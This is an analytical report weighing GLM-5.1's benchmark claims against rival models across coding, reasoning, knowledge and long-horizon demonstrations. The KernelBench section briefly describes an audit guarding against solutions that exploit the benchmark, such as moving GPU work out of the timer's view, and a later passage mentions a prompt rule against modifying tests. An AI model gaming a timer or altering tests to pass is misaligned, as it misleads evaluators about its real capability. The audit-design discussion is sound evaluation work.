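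GPT-5.4 would fall behind GLM-5.1 in the average if its Terminal-Bench score dropped by more than 9.5 points, to below 65.6%. That is quite possible with Terminus-2, given that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 12.6 points lower with it than with Codex. A 12.6-point drop would leave GPT-5.4 with 62.5% on Terminal-Bench and an average of 53.8, which would put GLM-5.1 second. If the average is based on both models' best reported scores, GPT-5.4 stays ahead by 58.0 to 56.7.

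GLM-5.1's lead over Gemini depends on NL2Repo. On the other two benchmarks, Gemini averages 61.4 and GLM-5.1 averages 61.0. To overtake GLM-5.1 on the three-benchmark average, Gemini would have to score above 41.9% on NL2Repo, 8.5 points more than it got.

Claude Opus 4.6's average depends on which SWE-Bench Pro score is used, since Z.ai listed 57.3% and Anthropic 53.4%. With Anthropic's figure, Claude's average falls to 56.2, still ahead of GLM-5.1's 54.9. GLM-5.1 moves into second place only if its average also uses the 69.0% it scored on Terminal-Bench with Claude Code. That comparison is hardly fair, because GLM-5.1's score would come from Anthropic's harness while Claude's would still come from Terminus-2. Claude would then need only 1.5 more points on Terminal-Bench to draw level.

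| Version of the average | GPT-5.4 | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GLM-5.1's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's version | 58.0 | 57.5 | 54.9 | 52.0 | Third |
| GPT-5.4 loses 12.6 points on Terminal-Bench | 53.8 | 57.5 | 54.9 | 52.0 | Second |
| GLM-5.1 at 69.0 on Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 at 53.4 on SWE-Bench Pro | 58.0 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 52.0 | Second |
| Without NL2Repo | 66.4 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 61.4 | Fourth |
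| Without Terminal-Bench | 49.5 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 43.8 | Second |
| Without SWE-Bench Pro | 58.2 | 57.6 | 53.1 | 51.0 | Third |

GLM-5.1 ranks second, third or fourth, depending on the version of the average. Ranking it first would require combining the changes in the second and third rows, which would give GLM-5.1 a better harness while taking one away from GPT-5.4.

Z.ai doesn't seem to have chosen tests that especially favoured its own model. The average leaves out the security benchmark CyberGym, on which GLM-5.1 scored highest of the four at 68.7, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 (66.6), GPT-5.4 (66.3) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (38.8).

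### First among open models

GLM-5.1 remains the best open model in the table under any of these adjustments. It beat the other Chinese models on all three tests, so it would rank above them whatever weight each test had.

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | NL2Repo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 58.4 | 63.5 | 42.7 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 56.6 | 61.6 | 37.9 | 52.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 56.2 | 57.0 (Claude Code) | 39.8 | 51.0 |
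| GLM-5 | 55.1 | 56.2 | 35.9 | 49.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.8 | 50.8 | 32.0 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none listed | 39.3 | none listed | none |

Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus was the closest, with the same average as Gemini. GLM-5.1 beat it, so the claim doesn't depend on whether Qwen3.6-Plus counts as an open model. MiniMax M2.7 had no Terminus-2 score, and its 57.0% came from Claude Code, where GLM-5.1 scored 69.0%.

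DeepSeek-V3.2 has no average because the model card lacks two of its scores, but it was not a serious contender. Ding and colleagues had measured it at 27.6% on NL2Repo. With that score and its 39.3% on Terminal-Bench, it would have needed 97.7% on SWE-Bench Pro to match GLM-5.1's average.

GLM-5.1 leads Qwen3.6-Plus by only 1.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, 1.9 on Terminal-Bench and 4.8 on NL2Repo. Chance could explain any one of these leads but is less likely to explain all three. However, Z.ai may have been better at getting high scores from its own model than from the others on each test. The claim also covers only the models in Z.ai's table.

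### The corrected version of Terminal-Bench

On 6 May, a month after Z.ai published its average, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Nine of those relied on outside software or websites that had since changed. Eight gave the agent too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach.

Other tasks had instructions that didn't match their tests. In query-optimize, for example, the instructions called for a PostgreSQL query but the tests were written for Spark SQL output, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly could fail.

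Z.ai had already made its own corrected version of the benchmark, which contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs. The company had clearly studied the tasks closely, which could have helped it train or configure its models for them, but its corrections also made the test fairer for everyone.

The repairs helped some models more than others. Among the model-harness combinations that Terminal-Bench compared, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code improved the most, by 12.1%. GLM-5.1 seems not to have improved at all. Z.ai's repository page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, lists GLM-5.1 at 62.0% on version 2.1, compared with 81.0% for GLM-5.2.

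The GLM-5.2 model card reproduced by AlphaNeural lists 63.5% for GLM-5.1 instead. Z.ai may have carried this number over from Terminal-Bench 2.0, since the Claude Code score of 69 beside it is also unchanged. The same table lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74%. If the average used these newer results, with 62.0% for GLM-5.1, GLM-5.1's lead over Gemini would shrink from 2.8 points to 0.5.

Newer models have since scored much higher than all four. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 89.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 75.3% on NL2Repo, 25.5 points above the best NL2Repo score in Z.ai's April table.

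## Results on reasoning, mathematics and knowledge tests

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GLM-5.1 in five of the seven rows for reasoning, mathematics and knowledge in Z.ai's table. The gap was wide in science and expert knowledge, but small enough in competition mathematics that it could be due to chance.

### What the tests cover

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), from the Center for AI Safety, has 2,500 very hard questions in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences. One published question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. HLE's developers selected hard questions by testing candidates on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, 2,158 of the questions are text-only. The other 342 include images, which GLM-5.1 can't read. A second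 language model judges whether each answer matches the correct one.

GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They were chosen from a set of 448 because experts got them right and most non-experts got them wrong. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

The other tests all cover mathematics. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students. It has two papers of 15 questions each, and every answer is a whole number below 1,000. HMMT, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is also for high-school students. Z.ai used the November 2025 event and the harder one from February 2026. IMOAnswerBench, which researchers at Google DeepMind created, has 400 olympiad-style problems with short answers. These tests check only the final answer, so a model doesn't have to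 write a proof.

### GLM-5.1 against the three rivals

Hugging Face's copy of the model card has these scores, in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 31.0 | 45.0 | 39.8 | 36.7 |
| HLE with tools | 52.3 | 51.4* | 52.1* | 53.1* |
| GPQA-Diamond | 86.2 | 94.3 | 92.0 | 91.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 95.3 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 95.6 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 94.0 | 94.8 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
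| HMMT February 2026 | 82.6 | 87.3 | 91.8 | 84.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 83.8 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 75.3 |

GLM-5.1 scored lowest of the four models on both HLE without tools and GPQA-Diamond. On HLE it trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by 14 points, or about 300 questions, which is far too large a gap to be due to chance. On GPQA-Diamond it trailed by 8.1 points, or 16 questions. If the two models' results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's lead is about 2 to 14 points, so this gap is probably real too.

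The mathematics results are much closer. Gemini's 2.9-point lead on AIME is less than one question out of 30. GLM-5.1 scored 93.3%, or 28 out of 30, in a separate run by LayerLens, whose *GLM 5.1 on AIME 2026* notes that most leading models now cluster near the top. The HMMT sets are about as small, so the 4.7-point gap in February is only one or two questions. On IMOAnswerBench, the largest of the mathematics tests, GLM-5.1 led Gemini by 2.8 points, or about 11 problems, which is roughly one standard error.

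GPT-5.4 averaged 94.4 over the four mathematics tests, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.3, GLM-5.1 at 88.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 87.9. On IMOAnswerBench, GPT-5.4 led GLM-5.1 by 7.6 points, which is more than three standard errors, so the evidence that GLM-5.1 trailed GPT-5.4 in mathematics is stronger than the evidence that it trailed Gemini.

### Humanity's Last Exam with tools

The other test on which GLM-5.1 beat Gemini was HLE with tools, where the model can look things up or run code before it answers. GLM-5.1 scored 52.3% and Gemini 51.4%, but the two scores don't cover the same questions.

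The copy of the GLM-5.1 model card has asterisks on its rivals' HLE scores but no footnote explaining them. Z.ai's earlier card for *GLM-5* explains that HLE scores are for the text-only questions by default, and that an asterisk marks a score on the full set. If the GLM-5.1 card follows the same rule, GLM-5.1 was tested on 2,158 questions and its three rivals on all 2,500, including the ones with images.

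Gemini's scores fit this reading. Google announced 44.4% without tools and 51.4% with search and coding tools, according to Beebom's *Google's Latest Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Is a Benchmark Beast*. Z.ai's table lists the same 51.4% with an asterisk, but its score without tools is 45.0%. That score has no asterisk and is presumably text-only.

If Gemini got 45.0% of the text questions and 44.4% of the full set right, it got about 41% of the image questions right. With tools, Gemini would be ahead of GLM-5.1 on the text questions if it got fewer than about 46% of the image questions right. Either model could therefore easily come first if both were compared on the same questions, and all four scores are within 1.7 points of each other.

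Tools raised GLM-5.1's score by 21.3 points and Gemini's by 6.4, though Gemini's figure compares the text-only questions with the full set. GLM-5.1 probably gains more from search because it has less knowledge stored in its weights.

### What changed between GLM-5 and GLM-5.1

GLM-5.1's reasoning scores are almost the same as GLM-5's. The table below shows how many points GLM-5.1 gained or lost on each test in Z.ai's model card.

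| Subject | Change from GLM-5 to GLM-5.1, in points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | AIME −0.1, HMMT November −2.9, HMMT February −0.2, IMOAnswerBench +1.3 | −0.5 |
| Knowledge and science, without tools | HLE +0.5, GPQA-Diamond +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Tool use and web search | HLE with tools +1.9, BrowseComp +6.0, τ³-Bench +1.4, MCP-Atlas +2.6, Tool-Decathlon +2.7 | +2.9 |
| Coding | SWE-Bench Pro +3.3, Terminal-Bench 2.0 +7.3, NL2Repo +6.8 | +5.8 |

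The largest gain of all was 20.4 points, on the security benchmark CyberGym.

This pattern suggests that GLM-5.1 is GLM-5 with further training, mostly on coding and other agent work. A model learns most of its facts while learning to predict text, a stage that GLM-5.1 probably didn't repeat.

Some of the reasoning tests had little room for improvement, especially AIME, where GLM-5 already scored 95.4%. That can't be the whole explanation, because GLM-5 scored only 30.5% on HLE and 82.8% on the February HMMT. The next model, GLM-5.2, is the same size and scored 40.5% on HLE, 92.5% on the February HMMT and 91.0% on IMOAnswerBench, according to its results table as reproduced by AlphaNeural. A model of this size could therefore reason considerably better than GLM-5.1 did.

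Z.ai's developer documentation says that GLM-5.1 improved in general intelligence as well as coding, and that its general capability is "overall aligned with Claude Opus 4.6". The company's own table offers little support for the claim about general intelligence. The comparison with Claude is fair for mathematics, but GLM-5.1 was five to six points behind on HLE without tools and GPQA-Diamond.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

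Artificial Analysis runs its own tests on every model, with the same prompts and scoring rules, and combines the results into one number, the Intelligence Index. *GLM 5.1 Aims for Long-Running Tasks* reported that GLM-5.1 scored 51, the highest of any open-weight model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tied at 57, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53. All four models ran in their reasoning modes, with GPT-5.4 and Claude at their highest effort settings.

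These scores are from version 4.0 of the index, which was in use from January to June 2026. It has ten tests in four categories (agent work, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning), and each category counts for a quarter of the score. The tests include HLE and GPQA-Diamond. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* describes the others, which include producing office documents, handling technical support, following instructions and answering questions about long texts. The six-point gap between GLM-5.1 and Gemini is therefore not purely a gap in reasoning or knowledge.

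GLM-5 had scored 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5 (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, so GLM-5.1 added only one point. Coding makes up a quarter of the index, so an improvement mostly in coding would have a limited effect on the overall score.

Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) lists GLM-5.2's scores and their gains over GLM-5.1, so some of GLM-5.1's individual scores can be found by subtraction. GLM-5.1 scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, which matches Z.ai's figure after rounding. It scored 28% on HLE, three points below Z.ai's figure. The two companies used different models as judges, which may explain some of the difference.

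GLM-5.1 scored 4.6% on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics problems, and Gemini scored 17.7%, according to AlphaNeural's table. That is about three problems against twelve. The problems are unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers. These scores are better evidence of a gap in reasoning than the mathematics contests, where both models were close to full marks.

### Knowledge and hallucination

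The index also includes AA-Omniscience, which tests how well a model recalls facts and whether it declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. A model gains a point for a correct answer, loses a point for a wrong one and gets nothing for declining. The total is scaled to a range of −100 to 100.

GLM-5.1 answered 24.2% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 29.4%. This rate is not the share of all answers that were wrong. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. If *c* is the share of correct answers and *h* is the hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is *h*(1 − *c*), and the score is

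100 × (*c* − *h*(1 − *c*)).

For GLM-5.1, the share of wrong answers is 0.294 × 0.758, or 22.3%. The score is 24.2 − 22.3 = 1.9, which rounds to the 2 that Artificial Analysis published.

Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 50%, according to BestHub's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Doubles Reasoning Power and Outperforms Claude Opus 4.6*. The same calculation gives it a score of about 30.

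| Share of all questions | GLM-5.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 53% |
| Wrong | 22% | 24% |
| Declined | 54% | 24% |

GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions, but Gemini answered more than twice as many correctly. GLM-5.1's hallucination rate is much lower because it declined more than half of the questions. Declining is still useful in a model that can answer fewer questions correctly.

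In February, before the GLM-5.1 update, Artificial Analysis attributed GLM-5's improvement on the test to the model more often declining questions it couldn't answer. GLM-5 scored −1, according to a Hugging Face post about that model, so GLM-5.1 gained three points.

GLM-5.2 answered only 25.1% of questions correctly, less than a point more than GLM-5.1, although its HLE score rose by 12 points in Artificial Analysis' tests. Z.ai seems to have found it much easier to improve the model's reasoning than to increase the number of facts it could recall. GLM-5.2 also wrote more, averaging 43,000 tokens per task compared with 26,000 for GLM-5.1. Longer reasoning can help with a hard problem but is less useful when the model never learned the fact it needs.

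### Why the index score later fell to 26.1

GLM-5.1 originally scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, but the hosting company Doubleword lists its score as 26.1. The listed score is lower because it comes from version 4.3 of the index, which Artificial Analysis introduced in September 2026 with a harder set of tests.

GLM-5.1's first large drop on the Artificial Analysis index, from 51 to 40, came with version 4.1 in June. Artificial Analysis removed the instruction-following test and replaced the technical-support test with a banking test. GLM-5.1 had scored 76% on the instruction-following test and 98% on the technical-support test, according to Doubleword, but got only 12% on the banking test. Gemini's index score fell from 57 to 46, according to Artificial Analysis, so the gap between the two models stayed at 6 points.

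Version 4.2 dropped GPQA-Diamond, another test on which GLM-5.1 did well, and added tests of long office projects and professional documents. Version 4.3 added a harder set of command-line tasks and a test of business software. When Artificial Analysis announced that version, the best models scored 53. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 26, down from 42 on version 4.1.

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. GLM-5.1's score of 26.1 can be compared with the 53 that the leading models scored in September, but not with the 57 that Gemini and GPT-5.4 scored in April. As of late November, Artificial Analysis listed no score for GLM-5.1 on the current version, 5.0.1.

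## Z.ai's demonstrations of work lasting hours

When Z.ai released GLM-5.1's weights, it claimed that the model could work alone on a single task for up to eight hours and ran three demonstrations to support this. They are fairly good evidence that GLM-5.1 keeps improving its work for longer than GLM-5 did. They don't show that it is better than Claude Opus 4.6, which did better in the one demonstration where both models faced the same limit. The most similar outside test stopped runs after about 90 minutes, and GLM-5.1 completed two of its 46 tasks.

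### Why Z.ai wanted longer tests

In *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, Z.ai argued that earlier models, including GLM-5, make quick gains with a few familiar techniques and then plateau early, even when given more time. Z.ai said GLM-5.1 runs experiments, reads the results and revises its strategy over hundreds of rounds.

SWE-Bench Pro can't show whether an agent's progress plateaus. An agent that repairs the calendar bug in 40 rounds gets full credit, so its score doesn't show whether it could have kept making progress on a longer task. The usual benchmark tasks are also short. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that most attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0 end in under 20 minutes. A plateau is visible only if the task allows continued improvement, such as making a program faster, and someone measures the result along the way.

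In its launch column, *GLM-5.1 Open Source* (2026), Z.ai also wrote that GLM-5.1 was the only open model capable of eight hours of continuous work by the criteria of METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI models can handle. The company gave no METR score for the model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that relates a model's success to task length. The resulting figures measure task length in human working time, not how long a model runs. A model might finish eight hours' worth of human work in 20 minutes, or spend eight hours on something a person could do in one.

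### The vector database

In the first demonstration, GLM-5.1 had to build a fast vector database. A vector database stores each item, such as a picture, as a vector (a list of numbers), and similar items have vectors that are close together. It answers a query by finding the nearest stored vectors. Z.ai used SIFT-1M, a standard set of a million vectors with 128 numbers each.

Comparing a query with all one million vectors finds its exact nearest neighbours, but slowly. Most systems therefore check only the most likely candidates and sometimes miss a true neighbour. Recall is the share of the true nearest neighbours that the search finds. The goal was to answer as many queries per second as possible while keeping recall at 95% or more.

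*A Leap Forward for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, a blog's summary of Z.ai's English announcement, reports that the model received a Rust program with the main functions left empty, and tools to edit, compile, test and profile the code. The standard test allows 50 turns, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the best result under that limit, at 3,547 queries per second.

For GLM-5.1, Z.ai removed the limit and let the model decide when to submit a new version for measurement. The model completed 655 iterations and made more than 6,000 tool calls. The figures below come from Z.ai's column and from VentureBeat.

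| Point in the run | Main design change | Queries per second |
|---|---|---|
| First version | Compares each query with every vector | 3,108 |
| Iteration 90 | Searches only nearby clusters, with 2 bytes per number | 6,400 |
| Iteration 240 | Scores candidates roughly, then rechecks the best | 13,400 |
| End of the run | Finds the right clusters faster and drops poor candidates sooner | 21,472 |

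At iteration 90, GLM-5.1 changed the program to sort the vectors into clusters in advance. The program could then compare a query with the centre of each cluster and search only the closest clusters. The model also changed the program to store each number in two bytes instead of four. This cut each vector from 512 bytes to 256, so the processor had less data to fetch.

By iteration 240, the program first scored the candidates using one-byte numbers, which is quick but imprecise, and then rescored the best ones using the two-byte versions. Later, the model grouped the clusters into larger "super-clusters", so the program no longer had to compare each query with every centre. The model also gave each query a single processor thread and ran many queries in parallel, which reduced the time spent coordinating threads.

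Z.ai counted six such changes of design. Each one briefly lowered recall, and the model then adjusted its settings to bring it back up.

The run supports Z.ai's argument, since large gains came hundreds of iterations in, but the gains did slow down. Speed doubled by iteration 90 and again by iteration 240, but rose only 60% over the remaining 415 iterations. Clustering and lower precision are also standard techniques for this problem, and an expert would probably have used them from the start.

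GLM-5.1's final speed was about six times Claude Opus 4.6's, but the comparison isn't like for like because Z.ai removed the 50-tool-call limit only for GLM-5.1. At its rate of about nine calls per iteration, GLM-5.1 would have completed only five or six iterations within that limit. Its first version was 12% slower than Claude's result, though Z.ai doesn't give the number of calls that version took in its column.

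The harness probably contributed too. GLM-5.1 can take in about 200,000 tokens at once, which is only 33 tokens for each of the 6,000 tool calls. The harness must have summarised or discarded most of the earlier work, and how well it did that could affect how long the model stayed productive.

### KernelBench

The second demonstration used KernelBench Level 3, which has 50 problems. In each, the model receives a complete machine-learning program written with the PyTorch library, such as a small language model or an image classifier, and has to make it run faster on a graphics chip (GPU) without changing the output. One common method is fusion, which combines several operations so that the chip doesn't have to store and reload intermediate results.

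VentureBeat reports that each problem ran on its own Nvidia H100 chip, with a limit of 1,200 tool-use turns. An audit checked that the solutions worked on new inputs and did not exploit the benchmark. It also checked that work stayed on the GPU's default queue, because a program could seem faster by moving work to a place the timer didn't measure.

Z.ai summarised the results with the geometric mean. If *s*₁ is the speedup on the first problem, *s*₂ on the second and so on, the geometric mean is

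(*s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*₅₀)^(1/50).

The geometric mean suits ratios better than an ordinary average does. If one program becomes twice as fast and another half as fast, the ordinary average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which suggests an improvement, while the geometric mean is 1, which indicates no overall change. A single very large speedup also affects the geometric mean less.

| Model or tool | Geometric mean speedup |
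|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5 | 2.6 |
| PyTorch's automatic compiler, at its most thorough setting | 1.49 |

The scores for the four models come from Z.ai's own chart, which The Decoder reproduced in *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*. In its launch column, Z.ai compared GLM-5.1 only with GLM-5 and the compiler, leaving out both Claude models. The chart has no results for GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

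The ratio of two geometric means equals the geometric mean of the ratios on each problem. Claude Opus 4.6's programs were therefore about 17% faster than GLM-5.1's on average, and GLM-5.1's were about 38% faster than GLM-5's. Calculating a margin of error for either gap would require the 50 individual results.

This is the best of the three demonstrations as evidence for Z.ai's argument, because GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 levelled off early while GLM-5.1 was still making progress after 1,000 turns. Claude Opus 4.6 was also still making progress, and it was ahead of GLM-5.1. Improving for that long was new for Z.ai's models, but Anthropic already had a model that could do so for at least as long.

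### The Linux-style desktop

In the third demonstration, Z.ai asked GLM-5.1 to build a Linux-style desktop as a web application, with no starting code and no further instructions. The harness ran the model in a loop. After each round, GLM-5.1 reviewed its work and decided what to add or improve.

According to The Decoder, after eight hours the desktop had a file browser, a terminal, a text editor, a system monitor, a calculator and games. Z.ai's column also mentions a VPN manager and support for Chinese fonts. The model took more than 1,200 steps, or about one every 24 seconds, and produced its first usable result after 20 minutes.

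Z.ai called this a "fully functional Linux desktop system" and equated it with a week's work by four developers, but gave no basis for that comparison. If Z.ai was referring to the same web application, the description is generous, because the application would imitate a desktop inside a browser without replacing the operating system.

The desktop has no score because there is no obvious way to put a number on how complete it is, how consistent it looks and how well it works in use. GLM-5.1 had to judge these qualities itself, and no person tested or reviewed the code during the run. The model wrote some tests and passed them, but they could only catch the faults they were written to detect. Z.ai acknowledged that reliable self-assessment on such tasks remained unsolved.

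Z.ai said most models build a taskbar and a few placeholder windows and then stop. It isn't clear whether the company ran those models in the same loop. If it didn't, some of the difference came from a harness that kept prompting GLM-5.1 to continue.

A long run can also produce a lot of bad code. In early 2026, according to The Decoder, the software company Cursor had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents work on a web browser for a week. They wrote more than three million lines, but the Software Improvement Group, which assesses code quality, ranked the result in the bottom 5% of the systems it had evaluated.

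### What a developer's own examples can show

A successful demonstration proves that a model can do something at least once, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed, especially if the developer could choose which run to publish. A model with only a 10% chance of producing a good desktop would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Z.ai's column doesn't give the number of attempts for the database or the desktop.

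KernelBench is less open to this problem because it is an existing benchmark and Z.ai reported an average over all 50 problems. Z.ai still chose which benchmark to present, but the chart it published shows its own model in second place.

Z.ai's benchmark table also includes Vending Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. GLM-5.1 finished with $5,634, more than GLM-5's $4,432 but well below Claude Opus 4.6's $8,018.

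Gert Labs, which runs its own benchmarks, was still collecting results when it wrote on Hacker News the day after the release that GLM-5.1 was more impressive at answering in one attempt than at working as an agent. It suspected "context rot", a decline in quality as a session fills with text. Users were already complaining about this problem.

### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

The most relevant outside test is Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, by Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent and several universities. It has 46 command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program, reproducing an experiment from a paper or playing a long game. In one task, which closely resembles Z.ai's first demonstration, the agent has to build a vector search service and repeatedly improve its recall and speed. The 17 models in the study earned an average of less than half the available credit on this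 task.

Each task has several graded parts. If part *k* has the score *r*ₖ, between 0 and 1, and the weight *w*ₖ, the score for the whole task is

*R* = Σ*w*ₖ*r*ₖ / Σ*w*ₖ.

An agent passes the task if *R* is at least 0.95. GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 ran in Terminus-2, with a limit of 90 minutes per task. Li and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Tasks passed, of 46 | Average rounds per task | Average minutes per task | Average cost per task |
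|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 | 197 | 74.9 | $10.95 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2 | 120 | 92.6 | $5.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 148 | 85.0 | $7.44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 302 | 79.3 | $25.77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1 | 195 | 89.3 | $11.93 |

GLM-5.1 matched Gemini and passed one more task than GPT-5.4, at about a fifth of the cost. There are too few passes to rank the three models, since the 95% confidence interval for two passes out of 46 is about 1% to 15%. GLM-5.1 also beat its successor, GLM-5.2, by one task. The gap between GLM-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.5, a newer model, is much too large to be chance.

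The 90-minute limit means this is not a direct test of the eight-hour claim. GLM-5.1 used nearly all its time on most tasks but averaged only 120 rounds, the fewest of the 17 models. At about 46 seconds a round, the 1,200 steps it took to build the desktop would have lasted about 15 hours. More time might have helped, though across all models, runs that hit the limit were usually far from finished.

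A second version of the benchmark shows more clearly how much extra time helps. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) corrected faults in the original tasks and grading, added 31 tasks and extended the time limit to three hours. Among 15 models, 42% of the successful runs reached the passing score only after the first hour. This supports Z.ai's view that short tests miss part of what a model can do.

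OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest model in that test and needed the extra time least. It passed 37 of the 77 tasks, usually in under half an hour. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 passed 12. Li and colleagues did not test GLM-5.1.

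## Outside coding tests that use one setup for many models

GLM-5.1 came third or fourth in each of three outside coding tests that ran all four models in one harness. In two of them, the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The third, DeepSWE, has much longer tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 56% of them while GLM-5.1 solved 18%. Even when models share a harness, their ranking can depend on which harness is used. Two groups ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the same SWE-Bench Pro tasks with different harnesses and got opposite results.

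### What a shared harness controls

When one group runs every model with the same harness, prompt and limits, nobody has tuned the setup to a particular model, so differences in scores depend more on the models themselves.

Many testers use mini-swe-agent, a very simple harness whose only tool is the command line. To repair the calendar bug, a model would search the code with the standard command `grep` and perhaps change a line with `sed`. Vals AI, a company that tests models, explains on its results page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that this leaves the work to the model instead of the harness, but acknowledges that a better harness may be possible for any given model.

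The drawback of a shared setup is that it may lack the tools developers trained their models to use. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, OpenAI trained its GPT models to edit files with `apply_patch`, while Anthropic trained Claude to use `str_replace_based_edit_tool`. In mini-swe-agent, both have to edit files with ordinary commands, so they may do worse than they would in Codex or Claude Code. This may matter less for GLM-5.1, which Z.ai itself tested in other companies' harnesses.

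A single instruction in the prompt could also make the same model behave quite differently. SWE-Bench Pro's standard prompt includes an instruction not to modify the tests, and GPT-5.4 wrote and ran its own tests in 18% of its runs there, compared with more than 80% on DeepSWE.

Running each model in its maker's harness would be closer to how customers use it, but the results would be harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* points out that some of these harnesses adjust a model's reasoning effort in ways that testers can't control.

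### Opposite results on SWE-Bench Pro

In April 2026, CAIS ran models on the 731 public tasks of Deng and colleagues' SWE-Bench Pro. It used Terminus-2, allowed up to 100 minutes per task and blocked access to existing fixes. For the SWE-Bench Pro leaderboard, Scale AI ran the newer models with mini-swe-agent and its usual limit of 250 turns.

| | CAIS's run, Terminus-2 | Scale AI's run, mini-swe-agent | Developer's own score |
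|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 59.1% | 57.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | 51.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4's lead, in points | −6.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 |

Claude Opus 4.6 won by 6.2 points in one test and lost by 7.2 in the other. Each score has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, and both leads are larger than chance would normally produce, even if the runs are treated as independent. The 13.4-point swing between the tests is more than three and a half standard errors. Differences between the setups must have caused most of it, but the scores alone can't show whether the harness, the limits or the effort settings were responsible.

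GLM-5.1's announced lead over GPT-5.4 was 0.7 points, about a twentieth of that swing. If Z.ai had copied GPT-5.4's score from CAIS, GLM-5.1 would have led by 7.9 points. With Scale AI's score, it would have trailed by 0.7.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.1% on Scale AI's leaderboard, 13 points behind GPT-5.4 and 8.1 points below the score Google announced. The leaderboard doesn't include GLM-5.1, and CAIS's write-up gives scores only for OpenAI and Anthropic models, so neither test can confirm Z.ai's 58.4%.

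Z.ai's table gives Claude Opus 4.6 an unexplained 57.3%, compared with Anthropic's figure of 53.4%. CAIS measured 56.7%, so Z.ai's number is at least plausible.

### When a developer's own harness helps

To check its setup, CAIS also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex. The score rose from 50.5% in Terminus-2 to 54.7%, three points below OpenAI's 57.7%. The smaller models gained much more. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 38.3% to 50.7%, and GPT-5.4 nano from 37.4% to 52.1%. GPT-5.4's lead over nano therefore shrank from 13.1 points in Terminus-2 to 2.6 in Codex, which shows that the harness can change the gap between two models even when their order stays the same.

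Three other sources allow similar comparisons for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6: Terminal-Bench's comparison of harnesses; Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests how well agents answer questions about a codebase; and SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard of recent programming tasks.

| Model | Benchmark | Shared harness | Maker's harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 54.8 | 77.3 | 22.5 |
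| GPT-5.4 | SWE Atlas | 36.3 | 40.8 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-Bench Pro | 50.5 | 54.7 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-rebench | 62.8 | 58.3 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 6.3 |
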